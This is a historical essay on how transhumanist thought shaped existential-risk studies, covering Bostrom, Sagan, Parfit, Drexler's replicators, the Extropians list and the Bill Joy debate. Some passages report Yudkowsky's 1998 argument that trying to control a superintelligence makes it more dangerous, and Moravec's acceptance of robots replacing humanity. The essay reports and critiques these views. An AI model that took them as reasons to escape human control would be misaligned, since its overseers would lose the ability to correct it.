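# How transhumanist philosophy gave rise to the study of existential risk

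## Transhumanism, existential risk and earlier thought about human extinction

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term in a 2002 paper, defining an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field's beginning as a unified area of research to that paper. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024.

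Nick Bostrom came to the study of existential risk from transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to transform human beings. In 1998 he and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association. The study of how technology might cause human extinction was thus founded by people who hoped technology would transform humanity, and they often had the same technologies in mind. Beard and Torres give the example of gene editing, which might one day slow or reverse ageing but might also help someone build an unusually dangerous pathogen.

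Transhumanists may have founded the study of existential risk simply because they took powerful future technologies seriously before others did, and so noticed the dangers as well as the benefits. A more troubling possibility is that their hopes for a transformed humanity shaped their idea of what counts as a catastrophe, which would give people who don't share those hopes less reason to accept the idea. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what transhumanists believed and how much other people had already worked out about human extinction without them.

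### Transhumanism before the movement

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits. The usual examples are ageing and limits on memory and intelligence. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, adds that transhumanists want the evolution of intelligent life to continue beyond the present human form and to speed up.

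A posthuman is a possible future being with capacities far beyond those of present humans. Posthumans might descend from people through many small enhancements. They might also come from uploading, the transhumanist term for scanning a human brain in enough detail to copy the mind and run it on a computer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) argues that transhumanism does not depend on anything so drastic, since memory drugs, genetic testing of embryos and anti-ageing medicine could together change the human condition considerably.

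Bioconservatism, the opposing view, rejects using technology to expand human capacities or modify human biology. Bostrom's main examples are the bioethicist Leon Kass, who feared for human dignity, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who thought that equal rights rest on something all humans share and that enhancement could destroy it. Bioconservatives also feared technology, so that fear alone does not distinguish the study of existential risk. Kass and Fukuyama worried about the consequences of successful enhancement, whereas Bostrom and his colleagues worried more about weapons, accidents and machines that could kill everyone.

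Bostrom traces the twentieth-century ancestry of transhumanism to British scientists between the wars. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, a bestselling essay that forecast a rich society in which genetics made people taller, healthier and cleverer and artificial wombs replaced pregnancy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more pessimistic a year later in *Icarus*, arguing that without more kindliness in the world, new technological power would mainly help people injure one another. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the scientist J. D. Bernal speculated about space colonies and bodies with bionic implants. Hopes for technology and warnings about it were therefore already being discussed together in the 1920s. Russell returned to his warning thirty years later, when there was much more to fear.

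The name "transhumanism" came later still, and many histories misdate it. Bostrom's own history says the biologist Julian Huxley coined it in *Religion Without Revelation* in 1927. But Dunér found a private note among Huxley's papers, dated 11 February 1951, in which Huxley tried out the word as a name for a religion of the future. Huxley wrote that he had noticed "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. He used the new word publicly in a lecture in Washington that April, and then in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", which reached a wider public.

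The wrong date comes from confusing two editions of Huxley's *Religion Without Revelation*. He published a revised edition in 1957, as he mentions in the acknowledgments to *New Bottles for New Wine*, the collection that contains the essay. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, report that the word occurs only in the revised edition, so a writer who cites the new text under the old date is wrong by thirty years. They also found that the French engineer Jean Coutrot had used *transhumanisme* at a conference in May 1939 (Dunér puts his first use in 1937), and that the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote of Saint Paul's transhumanism in 1940. Coutrot was a friend of Julian's brother Aldous, but Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone can establish whether the word reached Julian that way.

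Huxley believed that humanity should overcome its limitations and take charge of its own further evolution, and that no other species could do this. In 1942 he wrote that progress "hangs on but a single thread", by which he meant human heredity. The belief that a great future depends on one species is most of what a theory of existential risk needs. Huxley also felt a strong responsibility for that future, but he focused on managing evolution, with eugenics among the means, and his transhumanism did not become a study of how that future might be lost.

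### Three terms from moral philosophy

Human extinction would kill everyone alive. Whether it would be bad for any further reason depends on ethical questions that have nothing to do with technology, and readers need three terms to follow them.

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A programme that is certain to save 500 lives has an expected value of 500 lives. A programme with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000, so it ranks higher, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Applying this reasoning to human extinction requires a probability for something that has never happened. Hear This Idea's article *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* traces the possibility of assigning one to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas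 Bayes. His rule for updating probabilities opened the way to treating them as degrees of belief. Earlier methods had needed a run of observed cases or a known set of outcomes, as in dice.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while twenty billion with 50 each have a total of 1,000 billion. On this view, the larger population is the better outcome, even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the smaller one.

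On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters morally only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child she could have had but didn't. If that child would have been happy, a total utilitarian must count the missing happy life as a loss. On a person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong, because the child's absence is worse for nobody. Utilitarians disagree about this. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wanted utilitarians to make people happy but to stay "neutral about making happy people".

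If a war killed all eight billion people on Earth, total utilitarians and person-affecting theorists would both count the eight billion deaths and call the war an appalling crime. Only the total utilitarians would also count the lost happiness of everyone who would have lived afterwards. Most of the dispute about how much extinction matters is about this lost happiness, because one can make it almost as large as one likes by assuming a longer or more populous future.

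### Concern about extinction without transhumanism

Stories about the end of the world are very old, but most are not about extinction. According to Hear This Idea, Moynihan distinguishes religious apocalypse, in which a god ends the world for a reason and conscious life usually goes on somewhere else, from extinction, which would have no reason behind it and would leave the universe to continue without us. Beard and Torres explain why people came to this idea so late. Most naturalists denied that species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that certain huge bones belonged to vanished mammoths and mastodons. Before Darwin, many of them also placed humans outside the natural order, and religious teaching dominated thought about humanity's fate. Fiction writers took up the idea sooner than scientists did. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, about a plague that leaves a single survivor,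 in 1826.

The moral argument dates from the Victorian era. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) reasoned that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of that person's happiness. Future generations therefore count as much as the present one, except that our effects on them are less certain. He assumed that the average life contains more pleasure than pain, and concluded that population should ideally grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. This view is total utilitarianism.

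Writers on existential risk often quote Sidgwick's remark that extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for a utilitarian. Sidgwick was discussing celibacy. He wanted an example of conduct that does no harm when a few people adopt it but would be disastrous if everyone did, and he chose a universal refusal to have children, which he did not expect to happen. Hear This Idea stretches the sentence considerably when it presents the crime as a failure to prevent human extinction, but Sidgwick's premises support the broader claim. If universal celibacy would be so terrible because of the missing generations, then a catastrophe that prevented the same generations would be at least as terrible, since it would also kill people.

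Human extinction had been a philosopher's example, but nuclear weapons made it a practical question. Russell broadcast his talk "Man's Peril" on the BBC on 23 December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. The talk led to *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Pugwash publishes. Its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, warned that radioactive fallout from a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if war destroyed London, New York and Moscow, but that nobody would recover from universal death. This distinction later became central to the field. They also wrote that humanity stood to lose "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom".

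That sounds like the beginning of an argument from the value of the long-term future, but the signatories appealed to more immediate concerns. They complained that "mankind" was too vague a word to move anybody, and asked people to grasp that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. Somebody with a person-affecting view of ethics could accept every line of the document. The progress it promises is for human beings as they are, and doesn't involve anyone becoming posthuman.

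It was an astronomer who put a figure on the missing generations. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, discussed the new theory of nuclear winter, on which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, chill the planet and ruin agriculture. Some people had told him that the death of everyone was only about ten times worse than the several hundred million deaths that strategists already expected. Sagan thought this badly wrong, and his arithmetic is easy to reconstruct:

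- A successful species lasts roughly ten million years, and he allowed an average lifetime of about 100 years. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes.
- He held the population constant. At about five billion, the world's approximate size at the time, 100,000 lifetimes come to 500 trillion people.
- Set against a war that kills 500 million, the stakes of extinction are a million times greater.

Sagan's calculation does not include space travel, enhancement or population growth, so anyone who later wanted to say that extinction would prevent trillions of lives could use his figure of 500 trillion without accepting transhumanism. They would still have to believe that people who never come into existence count as a loss, but Sagan did not insist on this. He offered the figure to readers who wanted extinction "in numerical terms" and then named other measures of the loss, including culture, science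 and the significance of our ancestors' lives. A person-affecting theorist who rejected the figure entirely would have to address those measures separately.

The following year, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave the idea its best-known philosophical form. Parfit, who taught at Oxford, closed the book by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. With a population of five billion, the first war would kill 4.95 billion people and the second would kill 50 million more. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Survivors of the first war could in time rebuild civilisation, which had so far lasted only a few thousand years, and the Earth might stay habitable for another billion.

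Parfit thought that utilitarians should agree with him because of the happiness that would be lost, and that people who cared more about the sciences, the arts and moral progress should agree because these had hardly begun. The second group's reason matters for the later history because it shows that one can place an enormous value on humanity's survival without adding up well-being. The passage is still discussed, and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives it a section in its entry on Parfit.

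Parfit also found a serious problem for the person-affecting view. Many of our acts change who meets whom and when, and so which people will later exist. If a reckless policy leads to a world of poorer people, they cannot complain that it made them worse off, since without the policy they would never have lived. It is then hard to explain, on a strict person-affecting view, what was wrong with the policy. Parfit later held that an outcome with better lives can be better even though the people living them would have lost nothing by never existing. This does not prove total utilitarianism, and many philosophers accept the problem while rejecting any duty to create happy people. But it does mean that we cannot disregard future generations just because nobody in particular will be missing.

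By then philosophers were applying such ideas to policy. McMahan (1986) objected that the Cold War question of whether it would be better to be "red than dead" was too narrow, perhaps most seriously because it ignored how nuclear war would affect future generations.

John Leslie, a philosopher working in Canada, came nearest to a general treatment of human extinction. His book *The End of the World* (1996) covered dangers as different as nuclear war, disease, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments, and he put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at around 30%. He also defended the doomsday argument, which holds that our place in the sequence of human births is evidence that humanity will die out fairly soon. Our place would be unremarkable if humanity died out soon, but surprisingly early if it lasted long enough to spread through the galaxy, with trillions upon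 trillions of people. We should therefore raise whatever estimate of the danger we started with. Many philosophers reject the assumption that we can treat ourselves as random draws from all the humans who will ever live. The argument does not depend on any view about whether people ought to become posthuman.

Beard and Torres name Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees as the most notable other contributors to the field's foundation. They still see Bostrom's paper as a break from earlier work. They say it treated the risks together, while earlier authors had tended to study particular catastrophes, and that it widened the subject from extinction and the collapse of civilisation to anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential.

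The first of these reasons seems overstated. Isaac Asimov surveyed the whole range of possible disasters in *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979, as Beard and Torres themselves record, and Leslie did so again in 1996. The second is more convincing. In these arguments, Sidgwick, Sagan and Parfit were all concerned with human extinction, and none of them addressed the possibility that humanity might survive indefinitely but fall short of its potential.

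### Four meanings of "source"

Concern about human extinction clearly did not come from transhumanism. It is harder to say whether existential-risk studies did, partly because people on both sides of the question tend to confuse several meanings of "source".

The claim that transhumanism gave rise to the study of existential risk can mean that people who took part in transhumanist mailing lists and associations later wrote the field's founding papers and ran its institutes. Even a complete overlap in membership would be only weak evidence that transhumanist ideas shaped the field, because people can belong to a group without its ideas influencing their later work.

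The claim that transhumanism gave rise to the study of existential risk can also mean that the field's concepts came out of transhumanist debate. Testing this requires comparing the field's later definitions with the earlier ideas of Sidgwick, Sagan, Parfit and Leslie to see what was added. The idea that everyone might die was already available to all four. The idea of lost potential is more likely to be new, especially if it means the potential to become posthuman.

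Transhumanism may also have supplied the values behind concern about existential risk. Two people can share a definition of existential risk but care about it for unrelated reasons, one because she wants her grandchildren to live and the other because he hopes for a posthuman civilisation among the stars. The difference becomes apparent when these aims conflict, for instance over a technology that is dangerous now but necessary for a posthuman future.

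Finally, transhumanism might be a necessary premise of an argument for reducing existential risk, which is a question of logic rather than history. An argument depends on transhumanism if its conclusion no longer follows once we remove every claim that only a transhumanist would accept. Sagan's argument contains no such claim, so it does not depend on transhumanism. An argument would depend on it if it counted it as a disaster for humanity to live on happily but never become posthuman.

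The answers can differ. Even if the people, concepts and values all came from transhumanism, the case for preventing extinction could still hold without it, because the beliefs that lead a person to a conclusion are not always the ones that support it. An argument could also depend on a transhumanist premise that its present defenders, who have never belonged to any such movement, do not recognise as transhumanist.

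## 1986 to 2001: extinction enters transhumanist debate

### Drexler's self-copying machines

Transhumanists came to worry about human extinction mainly because of nanotechnology. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which Bostrom calls the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing. Drexler imagined an assembler, a machine that could build almost any structure that chemistry allows by putting individual atoms in place. An assembler could also build more assemblers, which would make its products cheap. If every machine copies itself once per round, one machine becomes about a billion after thirty rounds.

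Some transhumanists had a personal reason to want such machines because they had signed up for cryonics, which means freezing people who have died in the hope that future doctors will revive them. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) thought that reviving them would probably require mature nanotechnology, that uploading probably would too, and that stopping ageing might. Giving up nanotechnology would therefore mean giving up several of the movement's hopes of escaping death.

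The assembler's ability to copy itself also made it dangerous. Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. He also warned that tough artificial bacteria might turn the biosphere to dust within days. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted Drexler's warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* and wrote that nanotechnologists had come to call this the "gray goo" problem.

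Drexler's proposed defence was an "active shield", a system of protective nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere and fight off dangerous replicators. The shield would itself require advanced nanotechnology, so responsible people would have to master the technology before anyone else misused it. The danger thus became a reason to develop nanotechnology quickly. Foresight International's review of the book, *Engines of Creation*, sets out the reasoning. Competition and the hope of benefits drive technology forward, and faster change makes a fatal error more likely. The review concludes that people must get better at foresight, which depends on its premise that nobody can slow the change.

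In the same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute, which describes its original purpose as securing the benefits of revolutionary technologies while avoiding careless or malicious misuse and unintended consequences. Bostrom later counted Drexler among the transhumanists for whom existential risk was a central concern. But Drexler published his warning before the modern transhumanist movement had a magazine, an institute or an agreed name, so transhumanists took the warning from him rather than working it out themselves.

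In Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the later book *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler and his co-authors separated accidents from attacks. They gave "a clear yes" to whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" to whether anyone could keep the peace once armies had it. Engineers can guard against accidents by designing machines that stop working outside the laboratory, but a government could still choose to build machines without that safeguard.

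Many scientists doubted that assemblers were possible. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that non-biological assemblers were impossible, and mainstream nanotechnologists distanced themselves from Drexler's claims. Bostrom, who was sympathetic to Drexler, wrote in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in his reasoning. Joy had expected the breakthrough to assemblers by about 2020, but it did not come. This counts against the forecast more than against the pattern of thought, because transhumanists could apply the same reasoning to any technology that promised great benefits and might kill everyone. By the end of the 1990s, some were applying it to artificial intelligence.

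### The Extropians

In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, had changed his name from Max O'Connor as a constant reminder to keep improving. Bostrom credits him with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. More called his own version extropianism, after "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and gave it five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order was a libertarian idea, which he later replaced with "open society".

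None of the five is about avoiding disaster, but extropians did not have to believe that everything would turn out well. In 1998, Bostrom described dynamic optimism as the attitude that people can generally get the results they want, but only through hard effort and smart choices. Someone with this attitude can discuss catastrophes at length and will tend to look for technical ways to prevent them.

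The institute's most important creation was probably its email forum, the Extropians list, where many people first came across transhumanist views in the mid-1990s. Bostrom remembered its more thoughtful regulars as including Alexander Chislenko, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden. He said the list attracted people who liked futuristic ideas but did not necessarily join organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager who later wrote a great deal about the dangers of AI, was posting by 1996. That year Bostrom sent the list a racist email, for which he apologised in 2023.

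The group was small, but *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay by Ben Goertzel, says its magazine had several thousand subscribers before moving to the web in 1997, and describes the list as hugely active. Bostrom thought the quality of the discussions varied a good deal, but that the best were far ahead of anything in print. When a self-described layperson asked in August 1999 what Drexler had meant by an active shield, Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Active Shield Concepts*, admitted that he had not read the book for a while and compared the shield to a car's airbag. He also suggested a swarm of tiny robots flying close to one's body, which would protect far less than an immune system for the biosphere. The archive shows what individuals thought on a particular day, so a single post can't be taken as the view of the whole movement.

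Hanson's main contribution to these debates was a way to estimate the probability of future events. He wanted to create markets where people would bet on disputed scientific and technological questions, so that policymakers could use the prices as consensus estimates. An experimental version, the Foresight Exchange, let people bet points instead of money. Such markets would work less well for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it would happen.

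### The World Transhumanist Association and its two tragedies

Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted a more mature and "academically respectable" transhumanism, without the cultishness that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. Bostrom was then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics. The association had two founding documents, a short declaration of principles and a much longer FAQ. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the FAQ.

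On 27 March 1998, Bostrom posted a draft of the declaration under the title *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998) and asked for comments. Sandberg, Pearce and More had already contributed. Most of the draft's seven points concern transforming the human condition and the right to use technology to do so. According to the fifth, it would be tragic if technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions kept the benefits of technology from materialising, and "it would also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.

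The contributors called both outcomes tragic but offered no way of comparing them, so the draft gives no basis for deciding whether to accept a small risk of extinction for the sake of a large benefit. The tragedy in the fifth point is the extinction of intelligent life rather than of humanity specifically, so it would not have happened if people died out after building intelligent machines that carried on without them. The contributors also considered only advanced technologies, which leaves out asteroids and natural diseases.

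The contributors' complaint about prohibitions implied that a permanent worldwide ban on people using technology to transform themselves would be tragic, even if humanity survived in reasonable comfort for millions of years. Sidgwick, Sagan and Parfit had made no such claim in their arguments about extinction. In 1998 transhumanists still treated lost benefits and extinction as separate misfortunes, but Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk would cover both.

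Extinction was nevertheless a small part of how transhumanists described themselves. On 8 April, Bostrom (1998) announced in *Transhumanist Declaration* that a version was ready for use, and asked list members how they would explain transhumanism in one sentence. Neither his own answer nor Sandberg's mentioned danger. Bostrom wrote that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is good to use rational methods to overcome our biological limits. Sandberg preferred to speak of improving the human condition by rational means "in a life affirming way".

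The association revised the declaration several times. In the 2002 text, the lost benefits are no longer "enormous" and the technophobia is no longer "ill-motivated", but the words about extinction are the same. The version that the association's board adopted in March 2009 differs much more. Humanity+, as the association renamed itself, publishes this version under the names of Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), whom it credits with the original *The Transhumanist Declaration*. The 2009 version omits the complaint about technophobia and calls for the reduction of existential risks to be an urgent priority and "heavily funded", alongside work on health, the relief of grave suffering, and human foresight and wisdom. It also mentions moral responsibilities towards future generations.

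These words do not date from 1998, although the list of authors may suggest that they do. Dating them to 1998 is much the same mistake as dating Huxley's use of "transhumanism" to 1927, and it gives the false impression that transhumanists were campaigning for research on existential risk from the start. By 2009 Bostrom had defined "existential risk" and Oxford had an institute devoted partly to the subject, so the call for funding shows the new field's influence on the movement at least as much as the movement's influence on the field.

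Bostrom gave a fuller account of the dangers in *What is Transhumanism?*, which survives in a version he slightly revised in 2001. He listed ten possibilities that readers would hear discussed in the coming years, with "extinction of intelligent life" seventh, between vastly extended life spans and the interconnected world of the internet. He thought the risks were as enormous as the potential benefits. His main example was a terrorist group obtaining nanotechnology before anyone had built adequate defences. He was not sure such defences were possible, because attackers might have a decisive advantage. He also expected risks that nobody had yet imagined.

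His list also includes space colonisation. A single self-sustaining colony able to send out its own probes would start a process that could spread to millions of galaxies, and he thought it remarkable that humanity was so close to being able to start it. He did not argue in the essay that extinction would be especially bad because it would leave those galaxies empty. He spent more words defending technology from the people he called "biofundamentalists", who wanted to ban whatever they found unnatural. He ended the essay by telling transhumanist readers that their idea's time had come.

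### The case for haste

Some members of the Extropians list thought that waiting was the worst response to dangerous technology. They usually argued this about the Singularity, a predicted period of extremely rapid change. The statistician I. J. Good had supplied the central idea in 1965, which was that a machine much more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and these could do the same in turn. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

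Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, a letter that he posted on 28 November, expected a Singularity in about 2025. The date follows from his assumptions:

- He took the human brain to perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day 10¹². Closing a gap of 100,000 times takes about 17 doublings. At 18 months each, this is roughly 25 years, which leads to about 2021 or 2022.
- Once computers match human researchers, they do the work of improving computers. Each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next, so the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on. These add up to 36 months, by which time computing power has become infinite.

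Yudkowsky called the argument "totally implausible" in this bare form. Still, he told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years, and he meant it as good news. People would be able to redesign their minds, think millions of times faster and stop feeling pain. In the letter, he did not discuss any risk that they would die instead.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he used to believe the "Powers", the superintelligent beings of the future, would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one himself. By 7 September 1998, he was much less sure that he would survive. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out their taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept that the whole human race might die a painful death, and asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies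 giving birth to something greater". He reasoned that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years anyway, and that some generation would eventually have to choose between a Singularity and extinction.

Yudkowsky also wrote that his commitment to the Singularity would hardly change if the relevant probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. This makes some sense given what he believed about the alternative, although it sounds reckless. Somebody who cares only about survival should choose the Singularity whenever humanity is more likely to survive with it than without it. If humanity has almost no chance without it, even a small chance with it is enough. Because Yudkowsky also valued whatever would replace humanity, he could choose the Singularity even if humanity had no chance of surviving it.

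A list member who posted as den Otter, and who had commented on the draft Principles that spring, objected that people could not rely on surviving. Yudkowsky (1998) replied the next day in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He argued that the world was so unstable that only two outcomes were possible: people would die in a nuclear or nanotechnological war, or a Singularity would occur. He did not estimate how long the instability could last, which was a serious gap because a few decades of relative safety would give people time to make a Singularity less dangerous.

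Den Otter proposed that transhumanists use that time to acquire wealth, set up a research centre and create superintelligence by gradually enhancing human beings, so that people would stay in command. Yudkowsky thought that this would be too slow, since each round of enhancement would take at least a decade, and that the first enhanced people would build AIs anyway. He added that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

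More importantly, he thought that trying to control a Singularity, even to make it safe, would make it more dangerous. He argued that a superintelligent machine's behaviour would depend far more on the truth about the world than on how its makers had set it up. They could control it only by shielding it from that truth with "unstable forms of insanity", and an insane machine might destroy the Earth. This argument relies on what Yudkowsky later identified as an assumption of objective morality, that moral truths exist and a sufficiently intelligent mind will find and follow them. If intelligence does not lead to morality, there is no particular reason to expect an uncontrolled machine to be kind.

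Yudkowsky (2001) gave another reason for hurrying in a post of 16 January, *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*. He wrote that one of the main moral reasons for a Singularity was to stop the deaths of 150,000 people a day. This is about 55 million a year, or just under 1% of the six billion people then alive. If a Singularity would end death, and only people already alive count, then delaying it by a year would be worthwhile only if the delay cut the risk of killing everyone by about one percentage point. Yudkowsky did not do this calculation. People who accept his figure for daily deaths can still disagree about whether to hurry, because they may disagree about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

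### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, was horrified by these ideas and presented them to readers of *Wired* magazine in an April 2000 essay. He dated his anxiety to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and received part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, which predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology. Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He then turned to the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity. Next he reread *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

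Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier technologies because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person might cause a catastrophe. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and nobody made money by publicising the risks.

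Joy considered several ways to avoid the danger. Some people might escape into space, but most would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler's active shield might malfunction and destroy the biosphere it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system can attack its own body. Joy thought that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

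Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them in 1969, and international conventions followed, banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to deal with, because their commercial and military uses are not clearly separate. Inspectors would need access to private companies on an unprecedented scale, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrets. The precedent is also considerably weaker because Joy wanted every country to give up research that might cure diseases, not just weapons.

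Joy took his estimate of the danger from Leslie and based his hopes on the history of arms control, but he learned what to fear largely from Drexler, Kurzweil and Moravec. He believed many of their technological forecasts but did not share their wish for near immortality, which he called only one possible utopia. His essay is good evidence that transhumanists noticed certain dangers early because they took future technologies seriously.

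The replies began before most people on the Extropians list had read the essay. Clements (2000), who had read it, wrote in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* that he expected it to be a "watershed event". In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), posted on 13 March, another member who had seen only a description distinguished two ways that humanity "as we know it" might end. People might change into something else, perhaps no longer biological, or grey goo or an engineered disease might kill everyone. The member wrote that Extropians would accept the first but not the second, while many other people would think the two equally bad.

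The same member noted that Moravec went further and did not mind if robots replaced human beings entirely. Moravec called such robots our "mind children" and thought it no more tragic for them to succeed us than for ordinary children to succeed their parents. There were therefore at least three opinions about what had to survive: human beings much as they are, their transformed descendants, or any intelligence humans created. People who want to prevent "extinction" may mean different things by it.

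Max More's reply appeared on 7 May as Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. He added that governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If responsible people alone gave up the research, they would leave it to the hateful and the power-hungry. More wanted open societies to speed up their work, especially on defences against nanotechnology and engineered diseases. He accepted that AI might run out of control, and hoped that people would reduce the danger by merging with it.

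He also thought relinquishment was unethical because it would leave billions of people to suffer and die from conditions the technologies might cure. He wrote that, like Joy, he worried about the extinction of human beings, but that he saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". The phrase makes a fair point about how calmly people accept enormous numbers of deaths, but it obscures the distinction Sagan and Parfit had insisted on, since people who die of old age leave others to carry on.

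More also argued that relinquishment would not necessarily be the right choice even if it improved the chances of survival, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits, whereas he thought Joy valued safety, stability and caution above all. Anyone who agrees with More here might accept some additional risk of extinction for the sake of a transformed humanity. Transhumanist values could therefore conflict with preventing extinction, and no estimate of probabilities would resolve the disagreement.

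The institute tried to make the reply collective. In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, a press release of 18 May, More (2000) announced that Kurzweil, the artist Natasha Vita-More and a growing number of other transhumanists had joined him. Kurzweil (2000) published his own rebuttal, *Promise and Peril*, in October. According to the editors' summary, he argues that the new technologies are inevitable and calls for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

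Drexler's colleagues had already drafted such guidelines. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a partner organisation held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write safety rules for nanotechnology. The central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Designers could make replicators depend on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They could also encrypt a machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. The participants were encouraged that privately funded researchers had kept following the American rules for genetic engineering although they didn't have to.

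The participants were wary of a ban for a reason close to More's. They wrote that a ban might avoid the risks if it were 100% effective, but that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a few people working in secret, with little money and no open scientific literature, would probably make much slower progress than an entire industry. Anyone prepared to break a ban would also ignore voluntary guidelines. The participants only partly addressed this problem, by proposing to restrict such people's access to patents, technology and markets.

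The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. The institute invited Joy to discuss the guidelines in May 2000, and the next version included his suggestion that developers should have to take out insurance. Max More accepted that developers might voluntarily give up particular inherently dangerous designs. In early 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Bill Joy again* that the threats Joy described were all "more or less real" and that only his remedies were unworkable. After the 11 September attacks, Drexler (2001), in *Nanotechnology*, urged Foresight's members to give thought and money to preventing abuse of the technology. By then Joy's critics mostly agreed with him about the danger, but still disagreed about whether anyone could stop the research.

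### Changes of mind by 2001

In a post of January 2001, Yudkowsky listed changes in his opinions. He had once assumed that a superintelligence would turn out well by itself, but now thought that making it friendly might take additional effort. "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose designers deliberately make it benevolent, had replaced objective morality as his starting point. He had also come to think that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity. He signed the post as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

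This was a large change from September 1998, when he had thought that trying to control a Singularity would make it more dangerous. But he wanted AI to be early as well as safe. In the same list he moved up the expected date of the Singularity from 2025 to 2008, and he still wanted to stop the 150,000 daily deaths.

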